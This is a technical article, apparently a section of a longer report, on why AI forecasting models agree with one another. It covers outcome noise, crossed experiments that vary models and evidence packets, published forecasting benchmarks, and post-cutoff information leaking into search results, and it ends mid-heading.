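How much averaging helps depends heavily on the kind of question. When people estimate a distance, the true answer is fixed, so none of their error comes from unpredictable events. When economists forecast unemployment, the same surprise can throw off all their forecasts. In Mannes and colleagues' draft, averaging everyone's answers reduced the typical individual's error by 37% for the laboratory estimates but by only 21% for the economic forecasts. If the economists had been about equally accurate and their errors had correlated at 0.3, the average of a large panel would have had about √0.3 = 0.55 times the typical individual's error, a reduction of about 45%. The actual reduction was much smaller, so their errors were probably much more correlated than that.

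The human figure therefore can't be fairly compared with the models' figures. A fair comparison would correlate the errors of individual Metaculus users on the same 568 questions. If v is 0.084 and two users each have an error variance of 0.12, their errors would correlate at 0.084 / 0.12 = 0.70 even if their own mistakes were unrelated.

### Removing the outcome

The outcome disappears when the analyst subtracts one forecaster's error from another's:

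(f_A − o) − (f_B − o) = f_A − f_B

The gap between two forecasts is therefore unaffected by luck, and the analyst can calculate it before the question resolves. Aitchison and colleagues cite a related identity for the average of several forecasts, f̄:

(f̄ − o)² = average of (f_i − o)² − average of (f_i − f̄)²

The left side is the squared error of the average forecast. The last term is the spread of the individual forecasts around their average. It does not depend on the outcome, and it equals the amount by which averaging improves the Brier score.

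Small gaps between forecasts do not show whether the forecasters agree on a good answer or a bad one. To investigate this, the analyst can subtract a reference forecast, c, such as a market price or a human crowd's probability at the same moment, from each forecast and correlate the deviations f_A − c and f_B − c across questions. If both forecasters are above the reference on the same questions and below it on the rest, they probably share something the reference lacks.

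Errors in the reference enter both deviations, just as the outcome enters both errors. If w is the variance of q − c, and the reference's errors are unrelated to the forecasters' noise, forecasters that share nothing will still have correlated deviations:

correlation = w / (w + s²)

With forecaster noise of 15 points, a reference that typically misses q by 5 points produces a correlation of 0.10, and one that typically misses by 10 points produces 0.31. Both are far below the 0.87 from raw errors.

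An analyst can reduce this problem by measuring forecaster A's deviations from one reference and forecaster B's from another. If the reference is a large human crowd, the analyst can split it randomly into two halves and use each half's average. Random errors in the halves then no longer create a correlation, although any blind spot common to the whole crowd still does. The reference's date also matters, because if the crowd's forecast is a week newer than theirs, both AI forecasters will seem to have missed the same news. The evidence packets should also exclude the reference, since forecasters that copied it would show almost no deviation.

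A human crowd would be a poor reference if its members had copied the models. Spiro checked for this in 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crowd moved slightly towards the models' forecasts, but the movement that remained after allowing for movement towards the eventual outcome was not statistically significant. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, so the result is weak evidence that the crowd was independent.

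Outcome noise also complicates Spiro's comparison of human and AI errors by subject. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, the crowd's average errors in five subject areas correlated at 0.87 with those of the models. Spiro suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training text. But the crowd's average for technology, where its error was largest, came from only 16 questions. With so few questions, chance in the outcomes would typically move an average by about 7 points, and would move the crowd's and the models' averages together on any questions they shared.

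### Seven models at the 2026 World Cup

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts with and without search. Seven models from seven companies gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win in all 104 matches. They forecast each match at three points in time and with two prompts. The day before kick-off, two models' probabilities for the same match under the same conditions had an average correlation of 0.943 and a mean Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.0044.

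Half of the forecasts behind this figure came from models without search, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that shared news makes forecasters agree. Those models had only what they had learned in training and details such as the teams, date, stage and venue. The divergence was 0.00452 without search and 0.00432 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from about 20% less divergence with search to about 13% more.

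The models with search didn't always use it. Schröder and colleagues observed searches in 84.5% of the forecasts where search was available, and the rate for individual models ranged from 48.4% to 100%. Search improved accuracy, lowering the mean Brier score from 0.535 to 0.512. The score here is summed over three outcomes and can reach 2. Search didn't detectably make the forecasts more alike, perhaps because the models already had similar views of the teams' strength.

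The correlation of 0.943 also makes the forecasts look closer than they were. Averaging the seven models' forecasts improved the Brier score by 0.0047 compared with the average model. By the identity above, this improvement equals the models' spread around their average, summed over the three outcomes. With seven models, the average squared gap between two models is 0.0047 × 2 × 7/6 = 0.011, or 0.0037 per outcome, so two models typically differed by about 6 percentage points on each outcome. The correlation was still high because every model distinguished favourites from outsiders. Schröder and colleagues collected only one forecast for each combination of model and conditions, so some of the 6 points may be variation between runs of the same model.

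Any competent forecaster would have agreed with much of what the models predicted. Two hours before kick-off, the models with search had Brier scores between 0.497 and 0.529, and the bookmakers' closing odds scored 0.498. Schröder and colleagues have released the probabilities they derived from bookmakers' odds, which are a natural reference. Correlating the models' deviations from those probabilities would give better evidence of shared mistakes than the 0.943 figure does. But the models with search could also read odds online, so their forecasts may be close to those probabilities because the models copied the odds.

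Before the tournament, the seven models also picked the winner of each group, using two prompts, with and without search, which gave 28 sets of picks. All 28 named Portugal as the winner of Group K, which Colombia won. The picks alone don't show that this was a shared error, as Schröder and colleagues call it. If Portugal's true chance was 65%, picking Portugal was right and the result was bad luck. A shared misjudgement would be much more likely if every model gave Portugal 95% while bookmakers gave it 65%. All 28 picks were correct in ten of the other eleven groups. If favourites win about nine groups in ten, good forecasters should expect roughly one unanimous miss in twelve.

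### Comparing the reasoning

Similar probabilities can come from different arguments. Aitchison and colleagues point out that their models' reasoning may differ even where the probabilities are correlated. Most forecasters write an explanation, often called a reasoning trace, and the analyst can compare these traces by recording the same four items for each one:

| Item | What to record | In the rate-cut example |
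|---|---|---|
| Facts cited | Each factual claim, matched to the stored packet | Two unnamed officials call a cut likely |
| Base rate | The historical frequency used, and the group of past cases it comes from | The bank cut at 6 of its last 10 meetings |
| Decisive consideration | The point that the trace presents as settling the forecast | The officials' remarks |
| Counter-scenario | The main route to the opposite outcome | Inflation rises before the meeting |

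The coder should not see the model's name, its probability or the outcome, because a coder who knows that two forecasters agreed is more likely to find similarities in their reasoning. The items also need to be specific, because two traces that both mention base rates may use different groups of past cases and get very different frequencies. If a trace gives no base rate or decisive point, the coder should leave that item blank instead of guessing.

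Schröder and colleagues' analysis of 1,456 explanations illustrates why broad categories are not enough to measure agreement in reasoning. With search, the models mentioned recent form more often (by 68 percentage points), as well as betting odds (60 points) and injuries or line-ups (53 points). All seven models changed in the same direction, but their probabilities did not get closer together. Two explanations may both count as mentioning injuries even if they refer to different players on opposite teams.

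They also tested how reliable the coding was. A language model labelled every explanation in nine categories, and a person checked 196 of them without seeing the model's labels. For seven categories, the two agreed on at least 89.8% of the explanations. They agreed on only 57% for tournament context, a category that probably needed a clearer definition. Agreement on generic, unsupported claims was 83%, but Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.10:

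kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.10 here implies that the coders would agree about 81% of the time by chance. Unsupported claims were so rare that two coders who nearly always said "no" would mostly agree anyway. The same can happen when an analyst codes for an unusual decisive consideration, so the analyst should report kappa as well as percentage agreement.

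Once the traces are coded, the analyst can compare the cited facts with the Jaccard index, used earlier for articles. For the other three items, the analyst counts the share of questions on which two forecasters gave the same answer. These figures need two baselines. The first is the similarity between traces from different questions, which shows how much comes from habit and instructions. For example, every bot that uses the standard Metaculus prompt will produce a counter-scenario, because the prompt requires one. The questions should be similar, such as rate decisions by two central banks, because a rate decision and a rocket launch will have little in common. The second baseline is the similarity between reruns of the same forecaster on the same packet, which shows how much to expect when nothing has changed.

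Suppose two forecasters name the same decisive consideration on 60% of questions. If traces from different questions match 15% of the time and reruns of the same forecaster match 70% of the time, the two forecasters' reasoning is almost as similar as one forecaster's reasoning across reruns. If traces from different questions match 50% of the time, most of the similarity is unrelated to the particular event.

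The analyst should look at reasoning and probabilities together. If two forecasters both say 80% and both rely on the same remarks by officials, they probably depend on the same report. If one relies on the remarks and the other on falling inflation, the analyst has more reason to treat the forecasts as separate evidence, although the officials may have been reacting to the same inflation figures. If both rely on the remarks but one says 60% and the other 85%, they disagree about how much to trust the officials.

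Schröder and colleagues caution that their models' explanations do not reveal private reasoning or establish which information influenced the forecast. Their prompt asked only for a short reason, so the models could easily have left out considerations that mattered. A model might also take its probability from a betting price and then cite injuries as the reason. The coded traces can therefore only suggest which facts are worth changing in a rerun.

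## Experiments that separate shared evidence from similar models

In a tournament, each developer chooses both a model and a way of searching. When two bots agree, an analyst can see from their logs what they had in common, but not which part of it produced the agreement. To find out, the analyst can give each model the evidence that other forecasters gathered and compare the resulting forecasts.

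### The crossed design

The analyst uses several models and several stored packets of evidence for each question, each packet from a separate search. Every model forecasts from every packet, with its own search turned off. Each combination runs at least three times, and each model also forecasts from only the question and its background. With four models, four packets and three runs, each question needs 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 forecasts with retrieved evidence and 4 × 3 = 12 without it. A hundred questions need 6,000 forecasts but no new searches.

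| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| One model on two packets | Effect of the packet |
| Two models on one packet | Effect of the model |
| One model's response to a change of packet against another model's | Interaction between model and packet |
| One model on one packet, run again | Rerun noise |
| One model with a packet and without | Effect of having retrieved evidence at all |

All the packets for a question should come from the same day, because a newer packet could be mistaken for the result of a better search. Any summaries should be included in the packets, because models that wrote their own summaries would be forecasting from different text.

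Similar models tend to write similar queries, so they can also collect similar packets of search results. In the stored results, this effect of model similarity looks like shared evidence. To measure it, the analyst can have each model write queries for the same search service and compare how much their packets overlap.

### One question, two models, two packets

Suppose two models forecast one question from two packets, and each number in the table is the average of three runs:

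| | Packet 1 | Packet 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Model B | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.42 | |

With A1 standing for model A's forecast on packet 1, and so on, the three effects are:

packet effect = (A1 + B1)/2 − (A2 + B2)/2 = 0.68 − 0.42 = 0.26

model effect = (A1 + A2)/2 − (B1 + B2)/2 = 0.55 − 0.55 = 0

interaction = (A1 − A2) − (B1 − B2) = 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08

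Changing the packet moves the average forecast by 26 percentage points. The models differ by 4 points on each packet, but in opposite directions, so the model effect is 0 and the differences appear in the interaction. Model A responds more strongly than model B to the change of packet.

If both models had read packet 1, a reader would have seen forecasts of 70% and 66% and called them close, but the forecasts would have been 70% and 44% if model A had read packet 1 and model B had read packet 2.

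Some of these differences may come from random variation between runs. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of three runs has a standard error of 2.9 points. The packet and model effects also have a standard error of 2.9 points, while the interaction has a standard error of 5.8 points. A packet effect of 26 points is far too large to be noise, but an interaction of 8 points could easily be chance.

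The forecasts without retrieval are each model's starting point. If model A gives 0.52 and model B gives 0.58 with no evidence, packet 1 raised both forecasts and packet 2 lowered both. If they instead give 0.70 and 0.66, the same as with packet 1, then packet 1 changed neither forecast, and the models' agreement when given that packet probably comes from their training or the question's background.

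The crossed design measures the effect of differences between packets, so it cannot detect the influence of a report that all the packets contain. If the four rate-cut forecasters exchanged packets, every forecast might stay near 80%. The packet effect would then be close to zero, even if the agency report was the only reason they agreed. When the packet effect is small, the analyst should check the forecasts made without retrieval and run the models again with the suspected report removed.

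### Averaging over questions

Packet 1 may raise the forecast on one question and lower it on the next, so the average packet effect can be zero even when every single effect is large. The analyst should therefore square each question's effect before averaging. Squaring also makes rerun noise add to the result instead of cancelling out, so the analyst has to subtract it. If s² is the variance between single runs and R is the number of runs per combination, the corrected averages are:

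packet: average of (packet effect)² − s²/R

model: average of (model effect)² − s²/R

interaction: average of (interaction)² − 4s²/R

The square root of each gives the typical size of the effect. The plain average is still useful for models because it shows whether one model consistently gives higher probabilities than another.

The bootstrap is a simple way to put an interval on these averages. In a study of 100 questions, a program draws 100 questions at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. The program must keep all of a question's forecasts together, because they are not independent. It should also draw related questions, such as three about the same central bank meeting, as a group.

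Suppose the corrected squared packet effect averages 0.020 over 100 questions, with a standard deviation of 0.030 between questions. The standard error is 0.003, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.014 to 0.026. Taking square roots gives a typical packet effect of 14 percentage points, with an interval from 12 to 16. To test whether packets matter more than models, the analyst can subtract the squared model effect from the squared packet effect on each question and compute an interval for the average difference. Rerun noise adds the same amount to both effects, so it cancels in the subtraction.

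These intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of questions, but not from the choice of models or search services. Adding questions to a study of two models therefore doesn't show whether its results hold for other models.

### Cheaper tests

After two forecasters have each forecast from their own packet of evidence, they can exchange packets and forecast again. If each forecaster's new forecast is closer to the other's original forecast than to its own, evidence explains more of the difference between them than their models do. The analyst should also rerun each forecaster with its original packet, and should not limit the test to questions on which the two agreed closely. Some of that agreement was luck, so the gaps would tend to widen in a second run even if nothing had changed.

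Removing an article from every packet tests whether that particular article contributed to the agreement. Suppose the analyst removes the agency report, and the four rate-cut forecasts change from 78%, 80%, 80% and 83% to 50%, 62%, 57% and 68%. The average falls by 21 points, and the range widens from 5 points to 18. The report had therefore raised all four forecasts and brought them closer together. Removing an article also shortens the packet, so it is better to replace it with one of similar length on the same subject that doesn't make the same claim.

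Removing a single article doesn't show its influence on the forecast when another article repeats the same claim. Suppose a packet contains the agency report and two newspaper stories based on it. Removing the report might lower the forecast only from 80% to 79%, because the officials' remarks still appear in both stories. Removing either story would also change little. An analyst who tested the three articles one at a time would conclude that none mattered, although removing all three might lower the forecast to 59%.

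The analyst should therefore remove the claim itself from every article, summary and background paragraph that contains it, using the claim matching described earlier. Indirect traces may remain, such as a market price that rose after the officials spoke. Reversing the claim, so that the officials call a cut unlikely, also requires changing every copy. Otherwise, the packet will contradict itself.

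In another test, each forecaster reads a different subset of one pool of articles. If the forecasts differ more than when everyone reads the same subset, shared evidence was increasing their agreement. The subsets should be equally long in both conditions. The analyst should also keep all versions of one original report in the same subset. Otherwise, forecasters with different subsets may still read the same news agency story.

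### Metaculus's search comparisons

The 65 bots that Metaculus entered in spring 2026, all with one prompt, cover part of a crossed design. Most paired AskNews with different models, and eleven paired DeepSeek-R1 with different search set-ups. The scores compare each bot with the others on the same questions, so 0 is average and higher is better:

| Model | Search | Average score | 95% interval |
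|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | AskNews | 11.32 | 7.18 to 15.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high reasoning | AskNews | 8.94 | 6.35 to 11.53 |
| GPT-5.1, standard | AskNews | 4.56 | 1.33 to 7.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Perplexity Sonar Pro | 3.47 | −2.04 to 8.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AskNews | 3.23 | −0.29 to 6.76 |

With DeepSeek-R1, AskNews scored higher than eight other set-ups, including one with no research. Its interval overlapped with those of all but three: two versions of Exa and the search built into Gemini 2.5 Pro. Metaculus concludes that no search provider is clearly better than another. Because the bots answered the same questions, it would be better to calculate an interval for the question-by-question difference between two bots' scores than to check whether their separate intervals overlap.

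Similar scores do not show that the bots made similar forecasts. Suppose two events both happen. One bot gave them 80% and 20%, and the other gave them 20% and 80%. Both bots have an average Brier score of 0.34, but their forecasts are 60 points apart on each question. In general, if two forecasters have Brier scores B_A and B_B on the same questions, the typical gap between their forecasts (the square root of the average squared gap) can lie anywhere in this range:

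|√B_A − √B_B| ≤ typical gap ≤ √(B_A + B_B)

Two forecasters that both score 0.20 could give identical forecasts or forecasts that typically differ by 63 percentage points. Equal scores are therefore almost no evidence about whether forecasters agree, although very different scores do prove that their forecasts differ.

Metaculus's analysis reports the bots' scores but not the gaps between pairs of bots' forecasts. Metaculus offers to share data with researchers, who could compare those gaps among the eleven DeepSeek-R1 bots with those among bots that used AskNews. This would not be a crossed design, because two bots that both used AskNews may have received different articles. The search comparison covers only one model, so it cannot show whether another model would have responded differently to the same change of search.

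### Several models on the same stored evidence

Tao, Li and Fan (2026) came closer to a full crossing in *ForecastGym*. Every two days for two weeks from 14 September 2026, they collected new results from four search services for 150 open prediction-market questions. A language model wrote up to four queries that went to every service, and up to two follow-up queries for any service whose results had gaps. The services returned mostly different pages, and four in five web addresses appeared in only one service's results.

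Models from four developers later forecast from the stored results, and Tao and colleagues scored 144 of the questions. All four models used the results from two of the services, Tavily and Exa, and also forecast without evidence. One model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, used the results from all four services. These are the Brier scores on the last collection date before each event:

| Model | Evidence | Brier score |
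|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Tavily | 0.217 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Tavily | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Tavily | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tavily | 0.218 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Exa | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Parallel | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Serper | 0.255 |

Changing the search service moved Gemini's score by up to 0.043, mostly because of Serper. When all four models used Tavily's evidence, their scores differed by up to 0.027, mostly because of Claude Sonnet 5. The effect of the search service may also depend on the model. In a separate comparison without notes from earlier dates, all four models scored better with Exa than with Tavily, but only Claude Sonnet 5 improved significantly, which brought it close to the others.

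The formula above implies that Gemini's forecasts with Serper typically differed from its forecasts with Parallel by at least 4 points. Its scores with Tavily and Parallel are almost the same, but the typical gap between those forecasts could be anywhere from under 1 point to 66 points.

The published scores allow an estimate of how much the four models' forecasts differed on the same evidence. The models' Brier scores on Tavily's results average 0.225, and the average of their forecasts scores 0.219. By the identity in the previous section, the difference of about 0.006 is the spread of the forecasts around their average. A typical pair of models therefore differed by about 12 points, twice the gap between the World Cup models. Some of this difference is rerun noise, and some may come from the notes that each model kept from one forecast to the next.

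Gemini's forecasts also changed by an average of 5.7 points when it read only the pages selected by a keyword search instead of all the pages collected so far. Without repeated runs on identical pages, it is unclear how much of the difference came from the change in evidence.

The models' forecasts moved closer together as the events approached, but the accuracy of their average forecast barely changed, so the growing agreement was not a sign that they were converging on the right answer.

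Before an American football game between the Eagles and the Titans, Claude Sonnet 5 mistook undated pages about a 2018 win for news of the upcoming game, while the other three models read the same evidence correctly. A crossed design would reveal this error because it compares models on the same packet of evidence.

Another question required more than 225 ships to pass through the Panama Canal in a week. Every model's input stated that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, but three models gave probabilities between 43% and 60%, while the market gave 6%. Swapping any of these three models for another of them would not have exposed the mistake.

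For a new album, every search service returned first-week sales projections of at most 46,000 units, but the album sold 61,000. Exchanging packets between services would not have helped, because none of them had the missing information.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) directly reports the gaps between pairs of models' forecasts. The models received the same news and market data for each event, but many of their forecasts still differed widely. Versions of GPT-5 were close to each other, but Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, from the same model family, had an average distance of 0.43, the second largest of any pair. This distance combines the differences across all of an event's possible outcomes. If a question's Yes and No probabilities both count, 0.43 corresponds to a gap of about 30 percentage points.

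Models can disagree even when they receive the same packet of evidence or come from the same developer. Aitchison and colleagues found much closer agreement among several frontier models, so the effect of a shared packet probably depends on which models receive it.

### Two model families with and without news

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) compared forecasts with and without retrieval for small models from two families, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-8B. They used 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench and a fixed collection of 17.4 million news articles. The forecasters could retrieve only articles that a crawler had saved in the 60 days before the forecast date.

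| Model | Mean forecast without news | Mean forecast with news | Brier score without news | Brier score with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.159 | 0.250 |
| Hermes | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.192 | 0.226 |

Only 15% of the events happened. Retrieval narrowed the gap between the two models' average forecasts from 9 percentage points to 1, but it also moved both averages further from 15% and worsened both Brier scores. Always forecasting 15% would have scored 0.127, better than either model.

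The news contained some useful information. With news, the chance that a model gave a randomly chosen event that happened a higher probability than one that did not rose from 0.707 to 0.722 for Qwen and from 0.719 to 0.750 for Hermes. But both models also raised their probabilities overall. Lu and Zhang report that the mean forecast rose with the number of retrieved articles, from 0.20 with none to 0.46 with three to five. Questions with more coverage may differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that these models treated coverage itself as a sign that something would happen.

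Two forecasters with this bias could read entirely different articles and still make the same mistake. Comparing packets with each other would miss the bias, because every packet would push the forecasts upwards, but the runs without retrieval reveal it. The bias also depends on the set-up. A second Qwen forecaster, with a stricter article filter and instructions to emphasise base rates, had a mean forecast of 0.39 and a Brier score of 0.184.

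Qwen and Hermes could have disagreed on individual questions even though their means were nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.48. Two models would both average 0.48 over two questions if one gave 0.80 and 0.16 and the other gave 0.16 and 0.80. Measuring agreement requires the gap on each question, with an allowance for rerun noise. Two runs of the first Qwen forecaster with different random seeds differed by an average of 6 points. The two families also shared a news collection but may not have received the same packets.

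In separate runs, the same false articles moved both families' forecasts in the same direction.

### Giving each agent different evidence

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, tested whether a group of agents forecasts better when each has some evidence that the others lack. They used 375 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, each with up to 30 stored documents, and three agents that all ran on GPT-5.4-mini. Every agent received the half of the documents that best matched the question's wording. Each document in the other half went to only one agent. The agents made forecasts, read each other's probabilities and reasons, and forecast again. The final answer was an average that gave more weight to more extreme forecasts.

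| Evidence and procedure | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Half shared, rest divided | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| Half shared, documents allocated at random | 0.188 | 76.2% |
| 30% shared, rest divided | 0.191 | 75.5% |
| All shared | 0.193 | 75.7% |
| Half shared, rest divided, no discussion | 0.206 | 74.1% |

Dividing half of the evidence among the agents improved the Brier score by 0.015 compared with giving every agent everything. However, Li and colleagues also report an average of 0.189 over three runs of what appears to be the same set-up, with a standard deviation of 0.009. That average is only 0.004 better than the score for identical evidence, so the 0.015 improvement may be mostly due to chance. Their significance tests compare the full system with other forecasting methods, but not with the version in which the agents share everything.

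The two conditions also differ in how much each agent read. With 30 documents, each agent in the divided condition had 20 (15 shared and 5 of its own), while each agent in the shared condition had all 30. Reading fewer documents could itself improve or worsen a forecast. Giving all three agents the same 20 documents would separate the effect of different evidence from the effect of less evidence.

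The variance between the agents' forecasts was 1.7 times as high with divided evidence as with shared evidence, so typical gaps between forecasts were about 30% larger (√1.7 ≈ 1.30). This is direct evidence that giving agents the same documents brings their forecasts closer together, at least when the agents are copies of one model. The effect is moderate, perhaps because the agents with divided evidence still shared the most relevant half of the documents.

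Giving the agents different documents was not enough to keep them from converging. Discussion removed 90% to 92% of the variance both when the agents had identical evidence and when the evidence was split randomly, and 73% when it was split by relevance. The results are mixed support for the claim that unique subsets prevent herding, for which Xu and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence.

Li and colleagues also derive a formula for how dividing the evidence should reduce error correlation:

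correlation = ρ²σ²_pub / (ρ²σ²_pub + (1 − ρ)²σ²_priv)

Here ρ is the fraction of the evidence that all agents share, and σ²_pub and σ²_priv are the variances of the errors that come from shared and private documents. The correlation is 0.5 if half of the evidence is shared and the variances are equal, and 0 if nothing is shared. The formula assumes that errors from different agents' private documents are unrelated, although Li and colleagues acknowledge that documents on the same question overlap in topic. It also leaves out outcome noise, which would normally make the errors correlate even if the agents had read nothing in common.

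In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) varied both the models and the evidence. Each group contained either copies of one model or different models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and its members either shared the same information or each had a part of it. On 202 resolved Metaculus questions, discussion among different models with the same information significantly reduced their log loss, a penalty for giving a low probability to what happened, by 0.020, or about 4%. Groups of identical models did not benefit from discussion.

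This result suggests that different models can benefit from discussing their interpretations even when they share all their evidence. But discussion also makes forecasts more alike, so a test of why forecasters agree should use the forecasts they made before they saw each other's answers.

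## Information from after the cutoff date in search results

Several of the experiments above used questions that had already resolved. A forecaster that searches for news on such a question may find pages written or updated after the cutoff date, some of which report the outcome. Forecasters that read the outcome agree with each other and are right, so their results look like those of skilled analysts who worked independently.

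Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a merger closing by June at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three then find the same July page reporting that the merger closed, and they raise their forecasts to 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. The range shrinks from 40 percentage points to 2, and the average Brier score improves from 0.277 to 0.0005.

Leaked information matters most when someone uses a backtest to decide how far to trust agreement. Suppose three forecasters agree closely on 60 backtest questions. On 40 of them, a leaked page gave the answer, and all three were right. On the other 20, they found only evidence from before the cutoff, and they favoured the correct outcome 14 times. They were right on 54 of the 60 questions, or 90%, but when they agree on live questions, where no page can report the outcome yet, they would be right only about 70% of the time.

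Using different search services offers little protection. Many outlets report an event once it has happened, so two packets with no web address in common can both contain the result.

### How later information gets past a date filter

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on resolved Metaculus questions. One question, with a cutoff date of 11 November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The filtered search returned a missile database first published in 2017, whose maintainers had since added launches through 2023.

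Companies and statistical agencies also revise old figures. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many data services no longer carry the original numbers, so a backtest set in 2000 could use figures that nobody had at the time.

Search results for the missile question also included a 2016 article whose main text contained nothing from after the cutoff date. But the website had added a box of related articles, and one snippet in it described a launch in December 2023. Checking the article's date or main text would not have caught this.

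Some pages carry the wrong date. For a question about whether another state would join NATO before 2024, with a cutoff in November 2021, the search returned a page marked as last updated in 2020. Its text said that Finland had joined in 2023. Paleka and colleagues found a similar case when they searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize. They limited the search to January–September 2024, but it returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted the prize, which the committee announced in October.

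A page written after the cutoff date can also reveal the answer through what it omits. One question from October 2021 was whether there would be a war between the United States and Iran by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025 that included no such war, so a forecaster could reasonably conclude that none had happened.

Sometimes the cutoff date itself is too late. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) let models read pages dated up to the day before each question's recorded resolution. For a question about a race in Monaco, this rule allowed a report of the race dated the last permitted day, when the outcome was already public.

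### How common leakage is

The audit by El Lahib and colleagues covered 393 questions on Google and 389 on DuckDuckGo, with each question's opening date as the cutoff. A language model wrote 10 to 20 queries per question, and the group fetched about 100 pages for each. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then scored every page from 0 to 4. It had the question, the cutoff date and the correct answer. The scoring instructions illustrate the scale with a question on whether countries X and Y will ratify a treaty by 2024, asked in January 2021:

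| Score | Later information on the page | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, or irrelevant | "Copyright 2024" |
| 1 | On the topic but no help | The treaty's secretariat renamed a working group in 2024 |
| 2 | A weak hint | X joined a related initiative in 2023 |
| 3 | Strong evidence, or the answer to part of the question | X's parliament introduced a ratification bill in 2023 |
| 4 | The answer | The official registry shows that X ratified in 2023 and that Y is not eligible |

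Telling omissions can score at most 3. About a third of all pages contained something from after the cutoff date (33.2% on Google and 34.5% on DuckDuckGo), and most questions had at least one page with a high score:

| Highest-scoring page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 98.5% of questions | 98.2% |
| 2 or more | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 or more (major leakage) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 (answer revealed) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

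Older questions had more leakage, probably because their pages had more time to be updated. For cutoff dates in 2021 and 2022, 46% to 48% of pages contained later information, compared with about 27% for 2025.

To check the model's scores, two people labelled 134 pages. The model gave the same score as the people on 76.1% of pages, counting 0 and 1 as the same. A version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones was 0.85, so most errors were small. The model gave 23 pages a 4. People also gave 18 of these a 4, and gave the other five a 3. The model did not give a 4 to three of the 21 pages that people had scored 4. While refining the model's instructions, the group tested them on these same pages, so agreement might be somewhat lower on new pages.

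The percentages of questions are less certain than the page scores, because a wrong score on any one of about 100 pages could produce a false alarm for a question. If the model wrongly gave a 4 to one page in 500, about 18% of questions without a revealed answer would be counted as having one. The model gave no 4s to the 87 pages that people scored 2 or lower, but 87 pages are too few to rule out such a rare error. False alarms probably don't explain most of the result, because the questions in the group's forecasting test averaged 2.6 pages with a score of 4, and isolated errors would rarely produce more than one per question. The audit could also have missed leaks, because the model saw only selected passages of long pages.

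Most forecasters read far fewer than 100 pages, which reduces their exposure to information from after the cutoff date. But they usually keep the pages that seem most relevant, and a page that states the outcome is likely to be among them.

### What leaked pages do to forecasts

El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from different sets of the Google pages:

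| Pages in the packet | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Score 0 | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

With strongly leaking pages, the mean score fell by more than half. The median of 0.014 means half of the forecasts were within about 12 percentage points of the outcome. The mean is much higher than the median, so some forecasts must have been far off even with the answer in the packet. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it stated that the resolution criteria had not yet been met and that good forecasters favour the status quo.

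The group selected the 93 questions because each had at least one page that revealed the answer. The improvement therefore applies to questions with a serious leak and would be smaller across a whole backtest. The leaking packets also contained no clean pages, whereas an ordinary search would return a mixture, which might weaken the effect.

Using the same model to score pages and to forecast creates another problem, which El Lahib and colleagues acknowledge. gpt-oss-120b gave a page a 4 if it classified the page as revealing the answer, and it was then likely to interpret the page the same way when forecasting. Another model might have given some of those pages lower scores, or detected leaks in pages that gpt-oss-120b scored 0.

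This test involved only one forecaster, so it can't show whether leakage makes forecasters more alike. Ma and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They gave four models 300 questions with a fixed list of possible answers, and scored them on a scale where 100 is perfect. Each model answered without search, with a date filter alone, and with a date filter plus a second model that removed any result with later content:

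| Model | No search | Date and content filters | Date filter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

With only the date filter, every model scored 12 to 17 points higher than with both filters. The scores were within 1.4 points of each other, compared with 4.7 points with both filters. Leakage would produce this pattern, but four models are too few to rule out chance, and similar scores don't prove that the models gave the same answers. The score difference between the two filtered conditions is also an imperfect measure of leakage, because the content filter removed some legitimate evidence.

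### When later events change the ranking

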